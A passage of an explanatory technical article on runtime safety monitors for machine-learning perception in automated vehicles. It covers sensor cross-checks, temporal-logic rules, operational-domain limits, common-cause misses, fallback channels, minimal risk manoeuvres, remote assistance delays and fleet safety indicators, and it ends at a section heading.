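A vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 78 metres from 100 km/h.

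The monitor then drops every object outside the zone, so a disagreement about a distant parked car raises no alarm. It counts two of the remaining objects as a match if their class, distance, width and height differ by less than set tolerances, which the developers derive from a hazard analysis. Because the two sensors work at different rates, the monitor reports an inconsistency only if an object is still unmatched after a timeout. With a timeout of half a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 7 metres before the alarm.

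Widening the tolerances reduces false alarms but hides more errors. The published algorithm can also miss errors at any tolerance, because it lets one camera object match several lidar objects and its lists don't include direction. If the lidar reports two children side by side and the camera reports only one, both lidar objects can match the same camera object, and the monitor raises no alarm. Developers could fix this by adding direction to the lists and allowing each object only one match.

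A more basic limit is that the monitor treats two empty object lists as consistent, whether the road is empty or both detectors have missed a person lying on it.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in three scenes. When only the lidar channel detected a wooden dummy, the monitor raised an alarm if the dummy stood inside the safe zone but not if it stood outside. It also raised no alarm when both channels detected a traffic light. These tests confirm the logic but do not measure detection or false alarm rates. The channels were also less diverse than their names suggest, because both used the same type of image detector, YOLO Nano, and the team calculated distances from the lidar camera's data. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a later version on a test vehicle, which uses separate models for camera images and 3D lidar data.

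This monitor is more useful when the software gives one sensor priority, as in Madala and Do's example of a car that follows its cameras and ignores a pedestrian its lidar has detected. A planner that brakes for anything either sensor detects would not need the monitor to avoid an object that only one of them missed.

### Contracts with a time limit

Some monitors need no second sensor because they check the detector's output against a rule. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, call their version FAME, short for Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment. A silent failure is a confident but wrong output that produces no error message. Engineers write each rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured values must behave over time, and software turns the rule into a monitor. One example is

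G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0,0.1](conf > 0.8))

Here *G* means "always" and *F*[0,0.1] means "at some point within the next 0.1 seconds". Whenever an object classified as a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, the detector's confidence in it must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds.

Yang and Wang tested a related rule in the driving simulator CARLA, using a forward camera and the detector YOLOv4. The detector had to identify any pedestrian within 30 metres in a cone ahead of the car with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, low sun or street furniture that partly hid people. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs. The monitor reported 29 of these and raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs. It needed less than 0.1 per cent of the detector's computing time and under 1 MB of memory.

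In one run, the car turned into low sun, and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking disappeared without leaving the cone. In another run, a mailbox hid up to 40 per cent of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, which also triggered an alarm. The alarm was correct under the rule, but a car that stopped for every such dip would stop often.

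The samples are small, so 29 detections out of 31 are compatible with a true detection rate between about 79 and 99 per cent, by the standard exact method. Yang and Wang calculate that the false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent per run. If each run lasted a minute, that would be about two false alarms an hour.

Yang and Wang counted a failure when the detector's output broke the same rule that the monitor checks, so the 93.5 per cent does not measure the share of all dangerous errors that the monitor would detect. An error that the rule does not describe may be counted neither as a failure nor as a detection.

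In both missed failures, the detector classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule covers only objects classified as pedestrians, so the monitor had nothing to check. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a true pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". A simulator can check this because it contains the true identity of every object, but a car on the road lacks this information. An onboard rule would have to rely on something the car can observe. For example, it could require that an object labelled "statue" must not move. This would reveal the error if the pedestrian walked, but not if they stood still.

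Yang and Wang acknowledge that FAME cannot protect against unknown unknowns that no rule covers. But a rule can cover an effect without naming its cause. The rule in the glare example does not mention glare, so it would also apply if a reflection, a dirty lens or an unforeseen cause made the pedestrian disappear from the perception output. Engineers have to foresee the effect, which is easier than foreseeing every cause because there are fewer kinds of perception error than causes of them.

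### Missed detections that repeat

Comparing detections over time can reveal errors because objects rarely vanish from one frame to the next. *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes a method that tracks objects across frames and also compares the two images from a stereo camera. If the detector finds an object in one image but not where it should appear in another, the method reports a likely error. It needs no labels and works with any object detector.

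Missing an object in a single frame is usually harmless because the tracker, which follows objects over time, bridges short gaps. In a case study of a stopped car ahead, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* assumes that the tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses and that five more lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, fourteen misses take 1.4 seconds, in which a vehicle at 40 km/h travels about 16 metres. An alarm after five misses would leave 0.9 seconds to respond.

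Such a rule could raise alarms fairly rarely. If a detector misses a visible car in 10 per cent of frames, independently each time, a run of five misses starts about once in three hours of continuous tracking. But as with novelty alarms, successive frames are not independent, so longer runs, which are the dangerous ones, are more common than this calculation suggests.

The same paper's safety argument leaves out time and counts every missed frame of a stopped car as a crash. This gives a rate of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, or about 18 crashes an hour at ten frames a second. The assumption is deliberately cautious, but the resulting limit is too high to support a release.

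Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, propose combining monitors that work on three time scales. The first checks whether the present value is within its limits, the second looks for patterns such as oscillation in the recent past, and the third extends the current trend to predict a violation. If the lower limit for a detector's confidence is 0.8, only the third monitor would flag a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 to 0.85. They report test results only for the first kind of monitor.

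All of these checks depend on an earlier or neighbouring detection. *Failing to Learn* states that its method cannot find the error if the detector never detects the object. For example, if a person is already lying on the road when the car arrives and the detector never reports them, the checks have no detection to compare against.

### Limits on weather, road type and speed

A monitor for the operational design domain (ODD) checks whether road type, speed, light and weather stay within the limits the developers declared. The car can take the road type from a map, its speed from wheel sensors and the weather from a rain sensor or a forecast. In *Enhancing Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems by Supporting Operation Simulation*, Su, Kang and colleagues (2023) expect highly automated cars to detect when they may be leaving the ODD and to reach a minimal risk condition without human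 help.

Such a monitor is more likely to catch unforeseen conditions if the developers list which conditions are permitted rather than which are forbidden. Volcanic ash then falls outside the ODD even if nobody thought of it, whereas a list of forbidden conditions that omits ash would allow it. The car also needs a sensor that can distinguish ash from permitted conditions, since a rain sensor that reports only "wet" or "dry" may classify an ash cloud as dry weather.

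Developers can set the limits by measuring where the network begins to fail. Kaakai and Raffi did this for a network that inspects welds in a Renault factory. They changed the brightness and blur of test images and noted where performance dropped. LNE, a French testing laboratory, then evaluated the monitor on 11,000 images. It detected 90 to 100 per cent of the images that were too dark, too bright or too blurred, depending on the problem, but 21 to 32 per cent of its alarms were false. This is good evidence that simple image checks detect the problems they were built for, but a car's view changes constantly, unlike that of a factory camera pointed at the same kind of part all day.

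The fuzzy monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* learns its limits from the detector's mistakes. The researchers ran the detector YOLOv5x6 on images from BDD100k, a set of recorded drives, and noted which images contained a missed object. They described each image by eight conditions: weather, type of scene, time of day, blur, low contrast, and numerical values for brightness, clearness and contrast. From 6,127 images, the monitor formed ten groups, each with a typical example and a rule that maps similar conditions to reliable or unreliable perception. Membership of a group is a matter of degree, which is why the rules are called fuzzy:

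μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

Here *o* is the list of current conditions, *p* is the group's typical example and σ² measures the group's spread. An image whose conditions match the example exactly has a membership of 1, and the value falls as the conditions become less similar.

Two of the ten groups were unreliable, one of clear nights on city streets with very low brightness and contrast, and the other of overcast days on city streets. Engineers can read these rules and exclude the conditions from the ODD, which they could not do with an unexplained alarm from a neural network. However, the written exclusion gives exact values, such as a brightness of 18.167, but not the range it covers around them. The paper acknowledges that a single example may represent its group poorly. Posture is not one of the eight conditions, so no such rule can refer to a person lying down.

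### Safety gained and availability lost

A monitor that always raises an alarm misses no errors, but the car never drives. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore judge a monitored system by three measures. In the simple form that the fuzzy monitor study uses, they are

safety gain = wrong outputs that the monitor rejects / all inputs

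residual hazard = wrong outputs that the monitor accepts / all inputs

availability cost = correct outputs that the monitor rejects / all inputs

Suppose a detector is wrong on 100 of 1,000 frames, and the monitor rejects 80 of these and 50 that the detector got right. The safety gain is 8 per cent, the residual hazard 2 per cent and the availability cost 5 per cent. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate, here 10 per cent, so the sum should be the same for every monitor tested on the same data.

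The fuzzy monitor study compared its monitor with several others on new images within the reduced ODD. The table shows results for three of them, in per cent. "Hazardous misses" are those predicted in the study to cause a collision with a stopped car.

| Errors counted | Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misses | Random alarms | 20.2 | 19.4 | 23.6 |
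| All misses | Neural network | 3.3 | 44.2 | 5.0 |
| All misses | Fuzzy | 1.8 | 39.7 | 1.4 |
| Hazardous misses | Random alarms | 0.15 | 0.23 | 43.1 |
| Hazardous misses | Neural network | 0.48 | 0.09 | 76.9 |
| Hazardous misses | Fuzzy | 0.0 | 0.50 | 3.2 |

The fuzzy monitor rarely interrupts the system but does little for safety. It rejected about 4 per cent of the images with a missed object and none of those with a hazardous miss. The neural network rejected most of the images with a hazardous miss, but also about three quarters of the images without a hazardous miss. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the alternatives.

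*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* attributes the low gain to the reduced ODD, which leaves little for a monitor to improve. This is plausible for hazardous misses, which occurred in only about 0.5 per cent of the images, but unconvincing for misses in general, because the detector still missed something in about 41 per cent of the images. There are also too few hazardous cases to draw a firm conclusion. About 2,300 images lay within the ODD, so 0.5 per cent is roughly eleven images, and a monitor that detects a fifth of such cases could easily miss all eleven. The rows may also not be fully comparable, because safety gain and residual hazard add up to different totals for different monitors, from 40 to 47 per cent for all misses.

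Combining monitors helps, but the combination also rejects usable images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested three monitors on a network that guides aircraft to the runway. One checked the ODD, another looked for out-of-distribution inputs, and the third looked for inputs outside the network's scope. The network made errors on about 20 per cent of the images. Together, the monitors rejected about half of those images, at an availability cost of about 0.3. By the definitions above, roughly three in four rejected images were usable.

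All three measures count alarms on single inputs, so they do not show whether the alarms prevent crashes. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a more direct test, in which researchers simulate the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous behaviours it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. Applying this test to FAME would show whether its alarms came early enough for the car to stop.

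### Surprises that leave no contradiction

The table applies the three kinds of check to hypothetical cases that nobody on the team has foreseen.

| Case | Camera and lidar compared | Rule over time | ODD limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person lies on a dry road, and only the lidar detector reports an object | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Low sun hides a pedestrian whom the camera had detected | Alarm if the lidar still reports the person | Alarm | Alarm only if the limits cover glare |
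| Snow falls in a region where the team did not expect it | Alarm if the detectors disagree | Alarm if detections flicker | Alarm |
| Both detectors label a scooter rider "pedestrian" | No alarm | Alarm only if a rule limits a pedestrian's speed | No alarm |
| A person lies on a dry road, and both detectors miss them | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

A rule has to lead to the right response. A limit on pedestrian speed would reveal that the scooter rider's label is wrong, but in ISO's skateboarder example, the system uses the same idea to reject a correct detection. The contradiction is a reason to doubt only the label, so a safer design would keep the object, mark its class as uncertain and predict its path from its measured speed.

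If both detectors miss a person in the car's path, every check passes even though the car is about to hit them. How often this happens depends on how often both detectors miss the same object.

### Misses with a common cause

If a camera and a lidar channel each miss one object in 1,000, the joint miss rate of one in a million calculated earlier holds only if their misses are independent. Now suppose that a share β of each channel's misses has a cause that affects both. With *p* as the miss rate of each channel, the probability that both miss an object is

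P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If β is 5 per cent, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. Both channels then miss about one object in 20,000, some fifty times as many as if they failed independently.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss about |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 object in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5 per cent | 1 in 20,000 |
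| 20 per cent | 1 in 5,000 |

At 5 per cent, almost all of the joint miss rate comes from the common cause. Removing every other error from both channels would barely change that rate. A third channel would not help either if the same cause affects it.

Bad weather can produce this effect even if the channels fail independently within each kind of weather. Suppose heavy snow falls 1 per cent of the time and each channel then misses one object in 20, while in other weather it misses about one in 2,000. Each channel's average miss rate is still about one in 1,000. In snow, both channels miss one object in 400, so over all weather both miss about one in 40,000. Developers who multiplied the average rates would expect one in a million.

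Training data can also cause camera and lidar networks to fail together, as it can in an ensemble of networks, if engineers record the images and scans on the same drives. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) concludes from preliminary experiments that developers cannot assume that neural networks are independent, even when the networks use different sources of data. It adds that the findings do not apply directly to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar.

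Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer causes of failure, but they still share some. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of direct sunlight, which blinds a camera while a radar keeps measuring distances. Other problems, such as frozen frames or delays, arise before the software combines the data. These are faults in the sense of ISO 26262, but they can distort a comparison of sensors just as functional insufficiencies can. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) cites a hazard analysis that identified reflective and transparent surfaces as problems for both camera and lidar.

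Measuring the common share takes a lot of data. The failure-free formula for test drives can be applied to objects instead of kilometres. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the two channels jointly miss fewer than one object in 20,000 then takes about 60,000 objects without a joint miss. For fewer than one in a million, it takes about three million. The objects also have to be identified without relying on the two detectors, because an object that both miss appears in neither detector's list.

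### A channel that does not learn

One way to address common-cause failures is to make the second channel as different as possible from the first. One of Kaakai and Raffi's design principles is that a monitor should share no dangerous failure mode with the function it monitors. A channel without machine learning at least shares no training data with a neural network.

For example, a program could estimate the road surface from the lidar's points and report anything in the safe zone that rises more than 15 centimetres above it. It would not need to classify the object, so a sofa, a block of ice and a person lying down would all trigger a report. Of these checks, this one helps most with the last case in the table, because the lidar often receives reflections from the person even if a network trained on upright people discards them.

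Such a channel would miss a hole in the road or a thin sheet of ice, and it might report spray, exhaust fumes or a plastic bag as an obstacle. It shares the laser's physical limits, so heavy snow and transparent objects can still lead to common-cause failures.

The check also has a limited range. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, the gap between neighbouring beams is about 8 centimetres at 23 metres, the stopping distance calculated above for 50 km/h. Around three beams would hit a person whose body rises 25 centimetres above the road. At 78 metres, the stopping distance for 100 km/h, the gap is 27 centimetres, and all the beams might miss the person. The check is therefore much stronger on a city street than on a motorway, unless the car has a sensor with finer resolution or drives more slowly.

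## What the vehicle does after an alarm

The mildest response to an alarm is to slow down and keep larger distances. The vehicle can also stop using a sensor or network that it no longer treats as reliable, switch to a simpler way of detecting obstacles, or request advice from a person in a control centre. The most drastic response is a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle breaks off its trip and enters a minimal risk condition, usually a standstill.

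Developers cannot prepare a specific response to a hazard they have not thought of, so the vehicle's response to an alarm must not depend on identifying the hazard. It must also begin early enough to work.

### How much time there is

A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second. Braking at 6 m/s², it stops in 2.3 seconds and about 16 metres. Each half second of delay before the brakes act adds about 7 metres, whether the delay comes from the sensors, the monitor or the planner.

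Suppose a person is lying on the road 30 metres ahead at the moment when the car could first notice them.

| Delay before braking | Car at 50 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Stops 7 m short | Stops 20 m short |
| 1.0 second | Stops just in time | Stops 16 m short |
| 1.5 seconds | Hits the person at 33 km/h | Stops 12 m short |
| 2.0 seconds | Hits the person at 46 km/h | Stops 8 m short |

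At 50 km/h, a car that could have stopped just in time hits the person at almost full speed if it brakes one second later. At 30 km/h, the car can still stop in time after a delay of 2.9 seconds. A car that has already slowed down after detecting something unusual therefore has much more time to identify it.

Steering may still help when it is too late to brake. For a T-junction, *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives rough thresholds of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before the collision for steering around an obstacle, and 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for a controlled drift. Braking from 50 km/h at 6 m/s² has to begin about 1.2 seconds before the collision. But swerving depends on more information than braking in lane, because the car needs a free passage beside the obstacle and has to check for one using the same perception that the alarm has just indicated may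 be unreliable.

### Driving on with reduced performance

Graceful degradation means that a system reduces its performance in steps instead of failing all at once. Slowing down is the step best suited to unforeseen hazards because it helps against nearly all of them, but the alarm must come while the hazard is still some distance away. A false alarm also does less harm if the car only slows down, so developers can have the car slow down for a weak alarm and make an emergency stop only for a strong one.

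Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, argue that a vehicle should adapt its driving decisions to the capabilities it still has, but because such decisions can take seconds, it may also need a redundant fallback layer that compensates for critical errors much faster. They describe a design by Colwell and colleagues in which monitors report the health of the system, another component derives restrictions on the ODD, and a supervisor selects a mode of operation. A car with an unreliable view to the left might then stop changing lanes to that side. Such specific restrictions work for losses that engineers can name in advance, but only general ones, such as a lower speed, are likely to suit an unforeseen hazard.

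The next step is to exclude a channel that disagrees with the others. *Connected Dependability Cage*, from Clausthal University of Technology, describes an architecture that runs several perception networks side by side. If the function monitor finds that one network's object list differs too much from the others, a component called the voter leaves that network out of the combined result.

Outvoting the network that disagrees is the right response if that network is wrong, but in a situation nobody foresaw, that network may be the only correct one. If two camera networks miss a person lying on the road and a lidar network reports them, a majority vote removes the person from the result. As with ISO's skateboarder, it would be safer to treat the label as uncertain but keep the object.

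The Clausthal architecture also has a fallback channel that doesn't use machine learning. It groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters and compares each cluster with simple shapes of fixed size, such as a rectangle for a vehicle and a cylinder for a pedestrian. The car switches to this channel when an anomaly monitor detects that the scene differs from the training data, and then either continues under restrictions or comes to a controlled stop.

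Such a channel uses a list of shapes instead of training data. Gaps in training data therefore don't affect it, but it can still miss a person lying on the ground, who doesn't fit the shape of an upright cylinder. It helps with unforeseen objects only if it also reports clusters that fit none of its shapes. The car must also switch to the channel, and if the anomaly monitor gives the scene a low score, the car continues to rely on its networks.

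After an alarm, a vehicle can only use a fallback that is still within reach. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) addresses this with model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller repeatedly plans a short distance ahead. The controller must always keep a second plan that leads to a recovery set, a group of states in which the system can remain safe even when its own state is not fully known. For example, a car on a motorway might keep a gap open beside it so that it could still reach the shoulder. The researchers tested the method only in simulation. Their monitor sometimes triggered the fallback when the system would have stayed safe without it, and the method does not allow a return to normal operation afterwards.

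### The trial in Clausthal

The Clausthal team tested its two monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. A box on the roof held three lidars and four colour cameras covering all directions, a forward-facing depth camera, and a satellite navigation receiver for calculating speed and steering angle. For this first trial, the team used only the front lidar, one colour camera, the depth camera and the receiver. One open-source network detected objects in the camera images and another in the lidar scans. The anomaly monitor used only the colour camera.

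In the first scene, a box with a poster of a car on it blocked the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar network received a few points from the box and did not assign them to any vehicle class. When the box entered the safe zone ahead of the vehicle, the function monitor reported the contradiction and the vehicle made an emergency stop. With only two networks, a majority vote could not resolve the contradiction, but the vehicle could stop without determining which network was wrong.

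In the second scene, a person lay in the middle of the road, in the car's path. The training data contained pedestrians but none in this posture. The anomaly monitor flagged the person, the car made an emergency stop, and the system recorded the scene. The team then retrained the perception network on the recording and repeated the run. This time the network recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the car raised no alarm and made no emergency stop.

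The first run is encouraging because the car stopped for a person in a posture that was absent from its network's training data. The second is harder to interpret. The team counts the missing alarm as a success because the scene was no longer unfamiliar, but a person was still lying in front of the car, and the paper does not describe how the car's ordinary planning responded. The repeat also used the same scene that had supplied the new training data, so a different person at night on a wet road would have been a better test of what the network had learned.

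Two staged scenes in a car park cannot show how reliable the monitors are. The team describes its assessment as qualitative and gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or stopping distance. It tested each monitor separately and did not test the switch to the fallback channel. The trial therefore provides evidence for the emergency stop and the recording, but not yet for the graceful degradation that the team designed the architecture to provide. The researchers also staged the scene with the person on the road, so the person was an unknown unknown only for the network. They plan a quantitative evaluation on public roads.

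### Asking a person

If the Clausthal car cannot resolve a problem itself, it alerts a control centre, where an operator sees its camera images and lidar data. The operator can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to it. In an unforeseen situation, an operator has an advantage over every automatic response, because a person may recognise something that no developer thought of.

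Help from a remote operator also takes time. Experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described the steps of remote driving: the operator receives a notification from the vehicle, checks and confirms it, connects, assesses the situation, sends driving commands, brings the vehicle back to a safe state and hands control back. *LAVQA* (2025) defines the delay as the time the operator needs to understand and answer a question plus the time the network needs to carry the data in both directions.

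The network part of the delay is fairly well documented for American companies, because Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about it in February 2026. The table takes its delay figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on their replies, and adds the distance a car covers at 50 km/h while a signal travels both ways. Where there is only one figure, the distance is based on an assumed equal delay in each direction.

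| Company | Delay in one direction | Distance at 50 km/h, both ways |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | 3–4 m, at worst 14 m |
| Waymo, operators in the United States | 150 ms | 4 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 6 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | 5 m |
| Waymo, operators abroad | 250 ms | 7 m |
| Zoox | At worst 333 ms | 9 m |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the company's two figures as medians, so half of its messages take longer.

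The human part of the delay is much larger than the network part. Waymo's letter to the senator puts the average time from request to advice, including the network delay, at "a matter of seconds". If that means three seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres before the advice arrives, more than two and a half times its braking distance. A remote operator would be too late to save the person lying 30 metres ahead, and Waymo states that its requests for advice are not designed for real-time collision avoidance. The vehicle therefore has to slow down or stop by itself before it requests advice.

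The Senate office's report warns that dangerous situations can arise within tenths of a second and criticises the companies for setting their own limits on delay. That concern applies mainly to remote driving, in which the operator steers and brakes, rather than remote assistance, in which the operator only advises and the onboard system drives. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has identified a comparable limit for remote assistance. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) also considers remote assistance less sensitive to delay because the vehicle keeps control of speed and braking. For remote driving, it cites a recommendation by Cummings and colleagues to limit takeovers to speeds below 10 miles an hour (16 km/h) or to vehicles that have already pulled over.

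*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compares a remote operator's steering commands with a real vehicle's response over about 250 seconds of driving. The delay from the network and the steering system was mostly low but reached 750 milliseconds. In that time, a car travels about 10 metres at 50 km/h and about 4 metres at 20 km/h. The researchers consider the system safe below 20 km/h, but they judged this from the recorded delays and did not compare accident risks at different speeds.

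#### When nobody answers, or the answer is wrong

Remote assistance also fails if the connection breaks or all operators are busy. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that safety not depend on receiving an answer. Without one, its trucks would carry out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's letter describes a similar rule for a lost connection. Under these rules, remote assistance supplements the onboard fallback, which still has to work in the same unforeseen situation that led to the request.

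The companies also say that their vehicles reject unsafe advice. This is plausible when the advice conflicts with something the vehicle can detect, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. It is less convincing when the vehicle asks for help because it cannot judge the situation, since it then also cannot check the answer. The Senate office's report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. This case shows that the onboard check can fail, but not how often it does.

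All seven companies declined to disclose how often operators intervene, so outsiders cannot work out how much the vehicles depend on this help. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent, which it attributes to better lane changes and avoidance. These are shares, so they do not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

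### When stopping creates the danger

If nobody can resolve the problem in time, the vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. But a stopped vehicle can be dangerous too. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects publicly documented incidents. In Austin, Texas, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until responders moved the car. During severe weather there in 2024, several vehicles pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

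The collection draws on news reports, public hearings and official documents and concentrates on cases that went wrong, so it cannot show how often a stop does harm. It also does not show what would have happened if the vehicles had kept driving. It does show that a vehicle is not safe merely because it has stopped. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) concludes that a manoeuvre performed without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends in a standstill, since any other manoeuvre may end that way too.

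The international standard for these manoeuvres, ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), classifies them but sets minimum requirements and tests for only the two simplest types. In a straight stop, the vehicle brakes without following the lane, and in an in-lane stop it keeps to its lane. Both leave the vehicle in the path of other traffic. A second part of the standard is meant to cover stops on the road shoulder, but it was still a new project in August 2024.

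ISO 23793-1 also excludes the methods for detecting a failure and the decision to start the manoeuvre. ISO explains that too many different cases can lead to the manoeuvre and that the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. A manufacturer that follows the standard must therefore still decide for itself which alarm should stop the car.

#### Leaving the minimal risk condition

Other gaps appear once the vehicle has stopped. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) examines how a privately owned automated car gets out of a minimal risk condition. It lists nearly thirty reasons for a stop, from hardware faults and flash ice to combinations of events "beyond imagination". EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave the minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. According to Kröger and Brettin, ISO 23793-1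 always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes operation. Neither the regulations nor the standards specify in detail how the vehicle should get back into traffic.

This requirement makes sense for rain, which an operator can see has ended. It is hard to meet for an unknown unknown, because nobody can confirm that a cause has gone without knowing what it was. If a car stops because its monitor gave a high anomaly score and the operator sees nothing unusual in the images, the alarm may have been false, or the operator may have missed the same thing as the car. The operator also relies mainly on the sensors of the car whose perception is in doubt.

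The danger of waiting in a stopped car depends on where it is. Kröger and Brettin consider a stop in a motorway lane the most urgent case because the traffic behind is moving so much faster than the car. The hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop on a motorway. On urban and rural roads, the speed difference is smaller and drivers are more used to stationary vehicles. Kröger and Brettin's ranking is a reasoned judgement, and they describe the risk levels in their diagram as illustrative.

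How often the car stops matters as well. Kröger and Brettin cite work by Gyllenhammar and colleagues that judges minimal risk conditions by how often vehicles enter them, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation. As a simple estimate,

risk per hour of driving = stops per hour × minutes per stop × risk per minute in that position

Suppose a monitor causes one unnecessary stop per hour of driving and each stop lasts ten minutes. The car then stands still for about a seventh of the time. Shortening the stops to two minutes reduces the risk from standing as much as eliminating four out of five false alarms, provided that where the car stops and the risk of restarting stay the same.

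### Choosing where to stop and how to recover

One reply to the objection is to choose a better stopping place. If the alarm concerns an object directly ahead, the car has to brake at once and can look for a better position later. If it concerns a general problem such as a dirty lens or strange weather, the car may be able to continue slowly to a lay-by. At 20 km/h, it takes 36 seconds to cover 200 metres, but it can stop in less than 3 metres once the brakes act. Whether continuing is safer than stopping in the lane depends on how well the car can still detect obstacles.

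Tandon and colleagues want vehicles to take people into account in this choice, for example by recognising an emergency scene or following a police officer's gestures. These abilities would have been useful in Austin. But they also depend on trained perception, so they could fail when a uniform or gesture is unfamiliar.

Kröger and Brettin also discuss limited continued driving, in which a car "limps" to a shoulder, an exit or a garage. The car may lose its connection to the operator on the way, a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to start moving. This option suits a known fault better than an unexplained alarm. If one of two power supplies has failed, engineers can work out what the car can still do safely. But if they do not know why perception failed, they cannot be sure that driving slowly avoids the cause, although it reduces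 the harm if the failure happens again.

Some companies have prepared for remote recovery at very low speed. Tesla says in its letter that an operator may, as a last resort, take direct control at up to 10 miles an hour to move a robotaxi out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive. Waymo has a tool with which a specially trained operator can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles an hour, with fixed steering angles, from the adjacent lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training. During a half-second delay, a car would travel about 2 metres at Tesla's maximum speed and half a metre at Waymo's, which removes most of the timing problem. The operator still has to see whether anyone is lying in front of or under the car.

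National law may rule out some of these solutions. According to Kröger and Brettin, German rules let the operator choose among manoeuvres that the car proposes, or suggest another if the car requests one. In Switzerland, only a driver on site may move the car if its own system cannot.

In some cases, both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest dealing with these before the trip, by limiting the ODD to places where a minimal risk manoeuvre can end with acceptable risk. A car would then avoid a motorway section without a shoulder, even if it could drive there without difficulty. The manufacturer gives up some routes, but the measure does not depend on anyone foreseeing why the car might have to stop.

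## What deployed robotaxis show, and how fleets learn from them

The slow measures begin after a dangerous event. Someone detects the event, and the company records it, judges the risk, restricts where or when its vehicles drive if necessary, corrects the software, and tests and releases the correction. The process then repeats, because the correction may be incomplete or cause a new problem.

Robotaxis are well suited to this kind of learning because one company runs the whole fleet and can restrict or update every vehicle within days. American recall law also requires the company to disclose what happened and when. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026.

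### Duties after release

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires field monitoring to lead to a risk evaluation and, if necessary, a correction. Correcting a trained component usually requires retraining and renewed approval, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers.

UL 4600, the standard for safety cases, is more specific about what to measure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough. The standard uses safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and it tests one claim in the safety case. If the claim is that the cars stay out of closed freeway lanes, the indicator could be the number of wrong entries per 1,000 closures that the fleet passes. A value above the threshold means the claim is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt, whereas a crash count would reveal the problem only after a collision.

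An indicator tests a claim, and developers can't write a claim about a hazard they haven't thought of. As with the rules for runtime monitors, they can partly avoid this problem by measuring effects, for example by counting how often the car first detects a solid object in its lane too late to stop. The count would include a person lying on the road whom the car first detects at 10 metres. If the car never detects the person, the count will miss them unless engineers compare it with another source, such as a second sensor channel or a crash report.

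#### What regulators receive

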